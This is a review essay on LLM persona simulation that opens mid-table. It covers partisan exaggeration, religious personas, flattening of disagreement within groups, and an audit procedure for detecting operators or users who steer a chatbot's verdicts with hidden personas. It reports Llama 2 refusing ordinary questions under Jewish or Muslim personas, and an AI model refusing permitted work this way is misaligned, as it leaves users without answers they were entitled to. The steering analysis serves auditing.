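| Gemini Pro | 1.66 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.86 | 0.02 |
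| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | −0.33 |
| Human guessers | 0.44 | no data |

The human guessers, survey participants who estimated where the parties stood, also exaggerated, but less than any of the models. If both parties are distorted equally, GPT-4's γ on the election survey implies a difference ratio of about 2.8, and the guessers' γ implies about 1.9. Llama 3 8B's negative γ on the moral foundations questionnaire implies a ratio of 0.34, so that model made the parties too similar. On that questionnaire, the models mostly exaggerated how much Republicans value loyalty and authority, and were more accurate on care and purity.

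γ varied a lot between questions. On the election survey, its standard deviation was 0.71 for GPT-4 and 1.16 for the human guessers, both large compared with these averages.

The prompts also assigned no persona. The election-survey questions asked where the Democratic or Republican Party stood, and the researchers compared the answers with where the parties' supporters placed themselves. Politicians may be further apart than their voters, so a model could get a positive γ by describing the politicians correctly. The human guessers answered the same question, so the difference between GPT-4's 0.89 and their 0.44 is better evidence of exaggeration than the 0.89 alone. An auditor can avoid this problem by giving the model a Republican persona and using its average answer as the predicted mean.

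### Prompts that warn against stereotypes

Jeoung and colleagues also tried three corrective prompts. The first described the tendency to overestimate representative traits, then asked the question. The second asked the model to give reasons. The third showed the model its first answer and the description, then asked for a revised answer.

They scored the results with κ, which is based on the answer that the model makes most distinctive of Republicans. The likelihood ratio for that answer is how many times more often the model assigns it to Republicans than to Democrats, and κ is this ratio divided by the share of real Republicans who give the answer. For example, if the answer is 7 and the model assigns it to Republicans 40% of the time and to Democrats 2% of the time, the ratio is 20. If 20% of real Republicans choose 7, κ is 20/0.2 = 100.

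| | No correction | Warning | Reasons | Revised answer | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, election survey | 114.7 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 25.4 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, election survey | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, election survey | 10.8 | 16.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4, moral foundations | 157.4 | 47.9 | 48.9 | 18.5 | 23.3 |

All three prompts brought GPT-4's κ much closer to the human figure on the election survey. Qwen2.5 started below the human figure, however, so reducing its κ moved it further away. On the moral foundations, asking GPT-4 to revise its answers took its κ from far above the human figure to slightly below it. The paper says that κ was consistently highest without a correction, but the warning raised Llama 3 8B's κ from 10.8 to 16.9.

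A low κ doesn't guarantee a realistic gap between the parties, because κ depends on a single distinctive answer, while γ depends on the average. Qwen2.5's κ was below the human figure, but the model still pushed the Republican average too far from the Democratic one (γ = 0.76). An auditor who adds a warning about stereotypes should measure the gap again and compare it with the human gap, rather than assume that any reduction is an improvement.

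### Newer models playing Democrats and Republicans

Newer models still exaggerate. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents, then had each model answer the questions those respondents had answered. One survey covered policy issues such as climate, taxes and veterans' care, another covered federal spending, and the third was the 2024 General Social Survey, which included questions on abortion and sexual morality.

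The table gives the difference ratios for the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

| | Policy issues | General Social Survey | Federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.84 | 1.39 | 1.55 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 1.76 | 1.56 | 1.76 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 2.23 | not tested | not tested |

When the researchers compared two samples of real people in the same way, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.09, so chance doesn't explain these results. Both open models did best on the General Social Survey, the closest of the three to questions about acceptable behaviour. But that survey also covered crime, redistribution and confidence in institutions, and the ratio isn't broken down by topic.

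GPT-6.1-Sol exaggerated most, but some of the extra exaggeration could come from the test format. The model gave all of a persona's answers in one reply, whereas the researchers read the open models' probabilities for each answer option. A model that can see its earlier answers may keep its later ones consistent with them.

Telling the models that real people often hold mixed views didn't fix the exaggeration. Bang and colleagues could remove the excess gap by adjusting each party's simulated answers to match published results for that party. This necessarily works, but it requires the human answers, which someone asking a model for a verdict usually doesn't have.

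The wording of a political persona can also add to the exaggeration. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, turned answers from the 2020 election survey into personas for a simulated social network. If a respondent had given a politician or group an extreme rating, the persona included a statement such as "You love Democrats" or "You hate Donald Trump". With the full personas, the two parties' supporters separated almost completely. Removing a few openly partisan statements brought the level of ties between the parties close to that in real Twitter networks, even though the personas kept their ideology. Adding non-political details didn't reduce the polarisation.

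Michailidis and colleagues suggest that salience may explain this. A survey records what people think about a politician whether or not they care, but in a prompt each answer becomes an instruction that always applies. A woman who dislikes Trump may never think of him when judging a dinner guest, but the line "You hate Donald Trump" in a model's prompt might affect its judgment of the same guest. The simulation measured whom the personas followed and what they shared, not how they judged behaviour, but the finding is still a reason to leave strong feelings about politicians out of a persona when the question has nothing to do with them.

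*Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) finds that some models exaggerate the separation between Democrats and Republicans that survey respondents report, while the main error in others is underestimating how much contact people have with Republicans.

### Whom a self-driving car should spare

Political personas can also make models show disagreements that real people don't have. In the Moral Machine experiment, millions of people around the world decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it couldn't save everyone. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) put 10,000 such dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, using seven pairs of opposing personas, including old and young, male and female, and conservative and progressive.

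The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as whether the people at risk were young or old, or of high or low social status. For each factor, the researchers calculated each persona's preference between −1 and 1, where 0 means the factor made no difference on average. They measured the distance between two personas by squaring the difference on each factor, adding the squares and taking the square root.

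GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart. A difference of 0.16 on each of the nine factors would produce that distance, as would a difference of 0.48 on one factor and none on the others. Every other pair of GPT-4o's personas was much closer together. Among the human participants, however, conservatives and progressives made similar choices, and the largest differences were between age groups and between men and women.

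GPT-4o's conservative persona tended to spare people of higher social status, while its progressive persona tended to spare people of lower status. Human participants in every group, including progressives, leaned towards sparing those of higher status. The progressive persona therefore reversed progressives' preference rather than merely exaggerating it. It was also the furthest of GPT-4o's 14 personas from the people it was supposed to represent, at a distance of 1.16, compared with 0.90 for the conservative persona.

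All three models are old, and choosing who dies in a crash is very different from judging table manners. The participants also came from many countries, where "progressive" can mean different things, while the models may have portrayed American progressives. That could explain some of the mismatch, but the reversal is harder to explain this way because no group of participants shared the persona's preference.

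### Agreement with one's own side and rejection of the other

A model given a partisan persona can change its verdict by agreeing more with that persona's party or by disagreeing more with the other one. Dong, Chin and colleagues measured the two effects separately in *Persona Setting Pitfall* (2024). They asked GPT-4o to rate six Republican and six Democratic value statements from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), 100 times each. Some statements were close to social norms, such as that a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker.

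| | No identity | Republican identity | Democratic identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican statements | −1.53 | 0.90 | −2.54 |
| Democratic statements | 2.43 | −0.54 | 2.84 |

Giving GPT-4o a Republican identity raised its agreement with Republican statements by 2.43 points and lowered its agreement with Democratic ones by 2.97. A Democratic identity raised its agreement with Democratic statements by only 0.41 and lowered its agreement with Republican ones by 1.02. Dong and colleagues call the drop in agreement with the other side's statements out-group bias and conclude that it is at least as strong as favouritism towards the persona's own side.

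The limits of the scale partly explain this comparison. GPT-4o already rated the Democratic statements 2.43 without an identity, so with a Democratic identity its agreement with them could rise by at most 0.57, while its agreement with Republican statements could fall by as much as 1.47. For the Republican identity, the scale left more room for both changes, and the two changes were closer in size.

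The table also shows why a large shift isn't the same as an exaggeration. The Republican identity moved GPT-4o much further than the Democratic one did, but left the model near the middle of the scale on both sets of statements. The Democratic identity barely moved it and left it near the extremes. If real Republicans and Democrats disagree equally strongly with each other's statements, the Democratic persona exaggerates more, despite its smaller shift.

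Dong and colleagues compare each identity with the model's default, so their results can't show whether the persona or the default matches real partisans. The same is true of the severe blame ratings that Liu and colleagues obtained from authoritarian-right personas. Dong and colleagues' prompts also added a belief to each party label. The Republican prompt included the belief that the government should provide fewer services, and the Democratic prompt the belief that it should provide more. When the prompt contained only the label or only the belief, the pattern was the same but much weaker.

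### Left and right outside the United States

Most of this research concerns American parties, and the few studies of other countries measure different things. Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, had open models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as a liberal, a moderate or a conservative, and compared their answers with those of American and South Korean respondents. The average squared error was slightly larger for South Koreans (0.86) than for Americans (0.81). It was also larger for conservative personas (0.97) than for liberal ones (0.67) when each was compared with respondents of the same ideology.

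A squared error shows how far the answers were from people's, but not whether the personas were too extreme or too moderate. The prompt may also be faulty. The published example offers labels from 0, for "strongly disagree", to 5, but asks the model to answer with a number from 1 to 5. If the other prompts had the same wording, the models may have avoided answering "strongly disagree".

A study of Spain gives a better idea of whether political personas get the direction right. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), Yeste, Greco and colleagues used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to simulate readers of political posts. Each persona judged the same posts with no author named and under the names of three party leaders: Pedro Sánchez of the Socialists, Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the conservative People's Party and Santiago Abascal of the radical-right Vox. The personas had values and biographies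 but no assigned ideology. In a separate question, the model placed each one on a left-right scale.

Left, centre and right personas ranked the leaders in the same order as the corresponding voters did across 48 monthly surveys combined. But right-wing respondents, who matched the right-wing personas' order in every survey up to December 2024, have matched it in only 4 of the 20 since, as Abascal gained ground on Feijóo among them. The mismatch may arise because the model's knowledge ends in June 2024. A political persona can therefore misrepresent a group whose views have changed.

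Yeste and colleagues could compare only the order of the leaders, because the personas' reactions to posts and the respondents' ratings of the leaders are on different scales. Their results can't show whether the personas exaggerate the distance between left and right in Spain.

### Religious personas and believers

There is much less evidence on religion. The Moral Machine study is again the closest test to what an auditor needs. Kim and colleagues compared a "very religious" and a "non-religious" persona with participants of each kind. In all three models, the very religious persona was further from the people it represented than the non-religious persona was, but the difference was noticeable only in GPT-4o (0.96 against 0.81). The prompts didn't name a faith, and very religious people around the world follow very different rules on matters such as food, dress and alcohol.

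An auditor could test for exaggeration directly by asking a model to judge everyday behaviour as, say, a practising Muslim, and comparing its ratings with those of practising Muslims. The human ratings should come from people of different faiths in the same country. Otherwise the auditor might compare Muslims in Indonesia with Christians in the United States and mistake national differences for religious ones. Suppose Muslims and Hindus in India rated Sarah's dinner 0.2 points apart and the two personas rated it 1 point apart. The difference ratio would be 5, partly because the human gap is so small, so the auditor should report both gaps as well as the ratio.

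*Divine LLaMAs* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) tests personas of named faiths, but on emotions rather than norms. It gave seven models Jewish, Catholic, Protestant, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist and non-religious personas. Each religious persona was devout, practising or only culturally attached to its faith. The models then named the main emotion they would feel in each of 7,586 situations, such as a friend's betrayal.

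All the models tended to attribute compassion to Buddhists, regardless of how observant the persona was. Llama 3 8B often answered as a Jewish persona with "kvetch", a Yiddish word for complaining. As Hindu personas, Llama 2 models often named *ahimsa*, the principle of non-violence, which isn't an emotion, while Llama 3 models named *krodha*, or wrath. These contradictory answers suggest that the models were picking words associated with Hinduism rather than predicting how a Hindu would react. GPT-4o's answers differed little between faiths, except for Buddhists. The study doesn't compare each persona with believers, so it can't measure how much the models exaggerate.

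Religious personas can also make models refuse to answer. Llama 2 13B refused 56% of the questions when told to be Jewish and 32% when told to be Muslim, but almost none when told to be non-religious. The newer and larger Llama 3 70B refused almost none, and GPT-4o never refused.

Without a persona, current models rarely bring up religion. For *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), Wingate, Carty and colleagues asked 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 150 questions about everyday life, such as whether friends may lie to each other. Only about 8% of the answers mentioned religion, even though any reference to a faith, a religious leader or a practice such as prayer or meditation counted. The researchers had also asked 1,125 Americans whether they would expect such a reference, and the average answer was roughly "maybe".

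This gap is larger than it would be for ordinary questions, because Wingate and colleagues started with 343 questions and kept the 150 with the greatest mismatch. People can also expect an answer to mention religion without wanting it to, or without judging by religious rules. The paper is inconsistent about where models omit religion most. Its abstract says they neglect it in practical matters such as grief, but its results section lists grief among the topics on which they mention it more often.

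The finding still affects how to interpret a religious persona. If the default answer about lying to a friend almost never mentions God, a Catholic persona's answer that mentions sin will be easy to tell apart from it. Many Catholics might also mention sin, so the auditor has to find out how often they would before calling the persona a caricature.

Religious language in the question can change a model's judgment even without a persona. In *Western, Religious or Spiritual* (2023), Kucuk and Kocyigit asked models whether immoral or doubtful acts became acceptable when done for a stated principle. One prompt asked about abandoning children at hospitals out of duty to God and fellow humans. The GPT-3.5 models seemed more willing to accept an immoral act when it had a religious justification. The models are old, but the result is a reason to leave religious motives out of the scenario when testing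 a religious persona.

### Why models understate nations and exaggerate parties

Average difference ratios were between 0.43 and 0.49 for everyday norms in Eriksson and colleagues' 90-society study, but between 1.39 and 2.23 for American parties in Bang and colleagues' study. This contrast has several possible explanations.

The age of the models is not a good explanation for the studies' different results. Jeoung and colleagues tested older models on political parties, and the 90-society study by Eriksson and colleagues tested newer ones on nations. But GPT-6.1-Sol is newer than any of these models, and it more than doubled the gap between the parties.

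How much the models know is a better explanation for nations. The relative error from the previous section, 1 − 2*rd* + *d*², is smallest when the difference ratio *d* equals the pattern accuracy *r*. A model that knows little about how societies differ therefore makes smaller errors if it keeps its estimates close together. GPT-5's average pattern accuracy was 0.27 and its ratio was 0.49, so its estimated differences were too large for how little it knew. People write much more about what divides Democrats from Republicans than about where it is rude to read a newspaper, so models probably know the political pattern much better.

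But knowing more can't explain a ratio above 1, since the error is smallest at a ratio of exactly 1 even with perfect pattern accuracy. The overshoot may occur because political text comes disproportionately from people who care about politics. Bang and colleagues point out that consistent ideological views are concentrated among politically engaged citizens, and that their simulated respondents resemble a population of ideologues. A model that learned about Republicans mainly from activists, politicians and their critics would portray the average Republican as too partisan. This explanation fits Kozlowski and colleagues' finding that political personas change a model's internal representations in ways that resemble differences between liberal and conservative media. It remains an inference, because none of these studies varied the training text.

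American parties also form a pair of opposites, so "Republican" invites a contrast with "Democrat", whereas India has no single opposite among the other 89 societies. Exaggerating such a contrast is the kind of error described by the equation that Jeoung and colleagues used. The Moral Machine study offers some support, since the conservative and progressive personas moved GPT-4o much further apart than Western and Eastern nationalities did. However, the models in that study exaggerated human differences in general, so it doesn't reproduce the understatement of differences between nations. Bang and colleagues also gave the model one persona at a time, without mentioning the other party, so if pairing matters, the model must have learned the contrast in training.

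The question formats also differ, since Eriksson and colleagues asked for a society's average rating, while Bang and colleagues asked models to answer as individuals. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Jeoung and colleagues found exaggeration without using personas. The topic could matter more. The election survey's question on health insurance, for instance, has government insurance at one end of the scale and private insurance at the other, so the scale itself suggests where each party belongs. A scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate" doesn't suggest where India or Sweden belongs.

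The studies compared nations on manners but parties mostly on policy, so they can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the topic. Researchers could test this by having Democrats and Republicans rate the 150 everyday scenarios, then asking models to predict each party's average ratings. If the models still exaggerated the gap between the parties on behaviour such as eating or arguing in public, the party labels would be a likely cause. If they didn't, the exaggeration in the earlier studies probably came from the political questions.

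## Checking for disagreement inside the group

Suppose 60% of a group would accept Sarah eating with her left hand, and a model with that group's persona accepts it every time. An auditor who only compares majority verdicts will mark the model correct, even though its acceptance rate is 40 percentage points higher than the group's. If Sarah relied on the model's verdict at a dinner with ten members of the group, about four of them would disapprove.

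Flattening means giving a group one typical answer where its members disagree. A correct average rating can also mislead, because it can hide two opposed camps. The difference ratio and pattern accuracy use only group averages, so they don't reveal this split.

### A norm against a preference

In June 2026, Borah and colleagues released PACT, a set of scenarios in which a cultural norm conflicts with a personal preference, including the one about shoes in a Japanese home. The norms come from NormAd and CultureAtlas, a collection drawn from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote the preferences. In one Indian scenario, the norm is for guests to wait for the host before eating, but one guest wants to start while the food is hot. The model has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

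The researchers varied the country, age and gender of the two people involved, producing 318,720 versions. They tested GPT-5.4 mini and small open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Mistral almost always followed the norm, while Llama and GPT most often allowed people to act on a preference to ignore it. Most models were more lenient when both people shared that preference. They were also more lenient in Western and Latin American settings than in much of Asia and the Middle East, and towards foreigners than towards locals.

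The story characters' country moved the models' choices by 7.8 percentage points, compared with 1 point for their age and 0.7 for their gender. These figures don't measure the effect of personas given to the model. They also aren't quite comparable with each other, because Borah and colleagues report a spread across many countries but a difference between only two age groups and two genders. Country probably still matters more, given the size of the gap.

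### People agree least about their own country

To see how divided people are, Borah and colleagues recruited 200 participants in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each judged scenarios set in their own country, a nearby one and a distant one. They answered two questions: "What would you personally do if you were the actor?" and "What would most people in this situation consider appropriate?"

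The study reports 4,098 valid judgments on 63 scenarios. If 200 people each answered two questions on seven scenarios, they would give only 2,800 answers, so the total may include other responses, such as ratings of how important the norm was.

Agreement is the share of participants who chose the more common answer. The ranges in the table cover the two questions.

| Setting of the scenario | Agreement | Would follow the norm themselves | Thought following it was appropriate |
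|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own country | 80–81% | 66.0% | 69.3% |
| Nearby country | 89–91% | 74.5% | 77.7% |
| Distant country | 88–89% | 79.3% | 73.9% |

People agreed least about their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that people see familiar norms as more negotiable and understand foreign cultures through simpler ideas. One Brazilian scenario fits this explanation. A host offers coffee late in the day to a guest who prefers to avoid caffeine. Only 20% of Brazilians would accept the coffee in that situation, though 80% thought most people would consider accepting it appropriate.

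Group size could explain some of the difference. Results such as 20%, 66.7% and 83.3% suggest that often only five or six people judged a scenario. Five people drawn from an evenly divided population will show 69% agreement on average, because five people can't split evenly. The published agreement figures are therefore probably too high throughout, and more so for foreign scenarios if fewer people judged each of them.

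Countries differed in whether people were stricter with themselves or with others. Brazilians allowed the preference 12 percentage points more often when choosing for themselves than when judging what was appropriate, while South Africans allowed it 7 points less often. The models showed a larger gap between the two kinds of answer. Without a persona, they allowed the preference in 32.6% of personal choices but only 15.3% of judgments of what was appropriate.

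In one scenario, which closely resembles Sarah's dinner, a guest at a family meal in India can eat with the right hand or with whichever hand is convenient. Half of the participants who judged it would use the convenient hand, while 75% agreed on what most people would consider appropriate. These figures may come from only a few people, but they show why "unacceptable in India" is an incomplete answer.

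### Four ways to compare a model with a divided group

Borah and colleagues asked the models the same two questions and compared the answers with people's. The last column of the table applies each measure to the opening example.

| Measure | What it compares | 60% of the group accepts, the model always does |
|---|---|---|
| Majority choice | Whether the model chooses the answer most people chose | Match |
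| Rate error | The size of the difference between the model's rate and people's | 40 points |
| Signed gap | The same difference with its direction | 40 points too lenient |
| Uncertainty | Whether the model's answers vary most on the scenarios that divide people most | Needs several scenarios |

Agreement among people in a scenario is the share who make the more common choice, whether that is to follow the norm or not. Agreement among the model's answers is defined the same way. The measure of uncertainty is the correlation between these two values across scenarios. In the opening example, agreement is 0.6 among people and 1 among the model's answers.

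GPT matched the majority most often and also had the highest correlation with human uncertainty, but at only 0.24, the variation in its answers accounts for about 6% of the variation in how much people agreed. With personas, each model gave 20 answers per scenario, and on average 96.4% of them agreed about the norm and 90.7% about the personal choice. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so nearly all of the remaining variation must have come from the personas.

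The personas matched the participants' countries, ages and genders, but they didn't reliably reduce the rate error. The table averages the errors for the two questions, and an error of 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

| Model | Without a persona | With a persona |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.092 | 0.128 |
| Llama | 0.091 | 0.107 |
| Mistral | 0.158 | 0.168 |
| GPT | 0.145 | 0.107 |
| Qwen | 0.188 | 0.146 |
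| OLMo | 0.278 | 0.217 |

The GPT result is doubtful. Borah and colleagues write that GPT's error rose slightly, but their table shows it falling. GPT's errors with a persona are also identical to Llama's on both questions, which suggests a copying mistake.

The errors without a persona appear to measure differences in overall rates rather than differences in each scenario. Each model gave one answer per scenario, so its error in a scenario can't be smaller than the share of people who gave the less common answer. That share averaged roughly 10% to 20%, yet Llama's error on personal choices is only 0.030. DeepSeek's error of 0.112 matches the difference between its overall rate of allowing the preference, 38.6%, and a human rate of 27.4%, and the same human rate reproduces the other models' errors. A model that is too strict in half the scenarios and too lenient in the rest could therefore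 score well.

The errors with a persona don't fit this pattern, so the two columns may not be comparable. With overall rates in both columns, DeepSeek still gets worse and Qwen and OLMo still improve, but OLMo's improvement shrinks from 6 points to about 2.

Changes unrelated to identity had larger effects. A shorter, more direct prompt reduced the average error by 8.6 points, more than a persona did for any model. In its personal choices, OLMo picked the option that followed the norm 42% of the time when it was listed first and 88% when it was listed second.

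The study compared only small models with people, and all the prompts were in English. The binary choice also ruled out compromises, such as asking a Japanese host for slippers. Larger or newer models might do better with personas, but this study gives no reason to assume that a persona will make a model's answers as divided as the group's own answers.

### Outsiders' views and flattened groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that such failures follow from how models learn. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2025.

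Some researchers argue that a persona is likely to give an outsider's view of the group. Blind people who write about immigration online usually don't mention that they are blind. The words "a blind person" appear mainly in writing about blind people, much of it by people who can see. A model told to speak as a blind person may therefore reproduce what others imagine that person would say. When GPT-4 was given the persona of someone with impaired vision and asked about immigration, it mentioned that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border.

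They also argue that training causes flattening because it rewards the most likely text. This step is doubtful. Suppose 60% of a group writes "acceptable" and 40% writes "unacceptable", and a model gives "acceptable" a probability of *q*. The standard training penalty is then, on average:

−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)

The penalty is lowest, at 0.67, when *q* is 0.6, and rises to 1.85 when *q* is 0.99. Training on text therefore rewards a model for matching the split. Post-training is a more likely cause of flattening because it rewards the kind of answer people prefer. Wang and colleagues suggest this cause for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It may not be the only one, because they also found flattening in Wizard Vicuna, whose developers had removed moralising answers from its training data.

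To test both claims, the researchers compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 participants, covering 16 American identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants belonged to the group they answered for, while others answered as they thought a member would. For each identity, the researchers collected 100 answers per question from each model and each kind of participant.

They then used six measures of similarity to test whether a model's answers were closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members' own answers. The table shows how often the model's answers were significantly closer to the imitations, across all four models.

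| Persona | "What is it like to be…" a member of the group | Two political questions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 tests | 15 of 48 tests |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

The six measures use the same answers, so the tests overlap and 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than it looks. The effect also disappeared in the tasks closest to judging behaviour, such as deciding whether a message was offensive, where identity made little difference to the answers. The study therefore supports the claim about outsiders' views for descriptions of a group's life and for some political opinions, but not for judgments of manners.

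The evidence for flattening is more consistent. The models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every identity, model and measure. For example, the models often described being non-binary in terms of how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored, while one participant wrote about using both "he" and "they".

A hundred answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to receive only three of the five possible ratings on a scale. Comparing this with the human participants' ratings may exaggerate how much less the models' answers varied, because participants rated their own answers while GPT-3.5 rated the models', and a hundred people can use a scale differently even when they have written similar things. But the models' texts were also more alike in wording and meaning than the participants' texts, and that finding doesn't depend on the ratings.

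Even with the temperature raised to 1.4, GPT-4's answers varied less in meaning than people's did. It used as many unusual words and phrases as people, but only because it had started to write nonsense. Giving a Black persona a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought its answers closer to those of Black participants, though not in every model.

Penn State reports similar problems in newer models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Researchers compared the self-descriptions of more than 1,500 personas with those of real people and found that the models overemphasised race and reduced complex identities to stereotypes.

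PACT's participants agreed more about foreign countries than about their own, so what outsiders write about India may make its norms look more settled than they seem to Indians. A model that learned from such text could overstate how much Indians agree, though neither study traced this effect through a model's training data.

### Whether richer personas restore the variety

One reply is that these personas contained too little information. A model given only the label "a woman" can do little more than generalise, whereas a record of one woman's past answers could distinguish her from other women. Simulating many individuals from such records might reproduce the disagreement within the group.

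*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested digital twins, which are personas each based on one person's earlier survey answers. The model had to predict how that person would answer in new studies. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), accuracy across 164 outcomes was 0.748 with the full record, 0.746 with 14 demographic facts and 0.734 with an empty persona. Random answers scored 0.629. The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes.

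*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains why the extra information barely changed the accuracy. It reanalyses these predictions and three other datasets, and finds that much of the accuracy came from predicting the average answer to each question. If most people rate singing on a bus near 3, a model can guess 3 for everyone and rarely be far off. Predicting each participant's answer from the average of the other participants' answers was more accurate than the models in all four datasets.

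They therefore measured how well the models predicted each person's deviation from the average. In the digital-twin data, the model explained very little of this variation: 0.10% with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full record.

People's own inconsistency accounts for only part of the remaining variation. In another dataset, participants answered the same questions again about four weeks later, and 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable. Most of this stable variation was specific to individual questions. For example, a person might dislike one kind of behaviour much more than other people do. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation, compared with 58% recovered from people's earlier answers to the same questions.

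Fine-tuning (further training) on human answers restored much of the variety but assigned it to the wrong people. In the digital-twin data, it raised the typical spread of a model's answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but reduced the model's ability to predict an individual's question-specific views by more than half. With such a model, the correct number of simulated people might accept Sarah's behaviour, say 60 out of 100, but they would be the wrong 60. That would be good enough for estimating how divided the group is, but not for finding out what a 25-year-old woman from Mumbai would think.

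Political surveys can make personas look better than they would be on manners. The question-specific part that the model recovered was 13.4% of the variation in people's deviations on questions about support for policies, compared with 0.4% on other questions. In an American election survey, the model's answers were almost exactly as spread out as people's, with a ratio of 0.99. But if a model exaggerates the gap between parties and understates disagreement within each party, the two errors can cancel in the overall spread. Ahn and colleagues' ratio can't rule this out, so an auditor should also measure the spread within each party.

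*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia and Sharma, 2026) gives the reply some support. Jia and Sharma built personas from the background and survey histories of LISS panel members, then compared the personas' answers with the same people's later answers. The personas improved the match with the overall distribution of answers, especially on topics tied to stable attributes and values. But they still predicted individuals poorly, and they did worst on subjective questions and on questions where people's answers varied widely. Questions about contested behaviour are likely to be of both kinds.

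### Sampling personas for real dilemmas

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of sampling on judgments of acceptability in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They took 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, with 51,776 judgments of whether the writer's behaviour was acceptable. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the people's share.

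The best GPT models' answers differed from people's split by an average of 25 points, and the best Claude models' by 28. The errors were small when people nearly all agreed. When people were almost evenly divided, the GPT models' error rose to about 34 points, which is worse than tossing a coin for each answer. This often happened because a model kept giving the same answer, usually "acceptable".

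Russo and colleagues then gave the model a different persona each time, sampling ages and genders from those the forum's members had disclosed. In another version, they inferred members' age, gender and politics from the other forums those members used. Neither version did better than the GPT models without personas, and the errors were about as large as those of the best Claude models. Combining the answers of different models worked better, reducing the average error to 22 points.

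These models are now old, and age, gender and politics describe a person only roughly. Instead of these traits, the researchers' method samples moral values such as honesty or autonomy, based on how often people mention them when explaining their judgments on a topic. They report that this improved alignment with human judgments by 64.3%. Unlike an ordinary persona prompt, the method starts from people's explanations, so its success doesn't show that a model can work out on its own what a group disagrees about.

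## Testing whether a user or an operator can steer the verdict

Suppose a company gives its staff a chatbot that judges whether behaviour at work is acceptable, and an employee asks about a manager who shouted at a colleague in a meeting. Without a persona, the model would judge the shouting unacceptable. But the company wants fewer complaints, so it has tested several personas, found that "You are a veteran sales manager" changes the verdict to "acceptable", and put that line in the system prompt, which the employee doesn't see.

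This is steering, and a user can do the same with an identity cue. The argument that norm oracles are open to steering runs as follows:

1. A model's verdict depends on its persona.
2. Someone with an interest in the verdict can choose the persona.
3. The person who relies on the verdict may not see that choice.
4. The verdict can therefore serve the interests of whoever chose the persona.

The first premise generally holds. In the benchmark by Costa and colleagues, the ratings of all 15 models depended on their assigned character. But many average shifts are small, so a particular verdict may stay the same under every persona. Liu and colleagues point out that most studies vary only one trait at a time, whereas a company can combine a job, an age, a political outlook and a temperament until the verdict changes.

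The second premise is true of any operator that writes its own system prompt and any user who types their own question. It is only about opportunity, though, and there seem to be no figures on how often people use that opportunity.

Whether the third premise holds depends on the product. Users normally can't see the system prompt, and a user who shows someone else a verdict can leave out the line that assigned the persona. If an employee pastes "The AI says you were out of order" into an email, the recipient can't tell what the model was told.

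### Steering and honest adaptation

A user's identity can be a good reason for a model to change its verdict. An employee in Mumbai may write "I'm from India" so that the model judges shouting at work by local norms. Someone else may write the same words because they tried ten countries and India got the most lenient verdict. The honest user would still mention India even if the verdict went against them.

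An auditor can't observe that intention but can look for signs of it, such as an operator using the sales manager persona for complaints about managers and a strict personnel officer for complaints about junior staff. An operator has a good defence if it chose one persona before seeing any verdicts and uses it for every case.

Some facts should change the verdict whoever supplies them. For example, shouting was fine if the colleague was about to step in front of a forklift. Such a fact should go in the description of the case, where others can dispute it, rather than in a persona that merely makes the model more tolerant of shouting.

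### Counting the personas that give the wanted verdict

There appears to be no published study in which someone deliberately searches for a persona that gives a wanted verdict on everyday behaviour. The studies of persona shifts come closest, but they report averages or compare fixed groups, while someone steering a verdict needs only one persona that works. An auditor can test for this directly:

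1. Collect cases with the same default verdict, such as "unacceptable", and write down the opposite verdict as the wanted one.
2. Ask someone with no stake in the outcome to list personas that they could defend for each case, before anyone sees the verdicts. For the shouting, these might include a personnel officer, a mediator and an experienced manager in the same industry.
3. Run each persona several times and take its most common verdict.
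4. Do the same with an equal number of neutral rewordings that contain no persona.
5. Record every verdict and refusal.
6. Report the share of cases in which at least one persona gives the wanted verdict, next to the same share for the rewordings.

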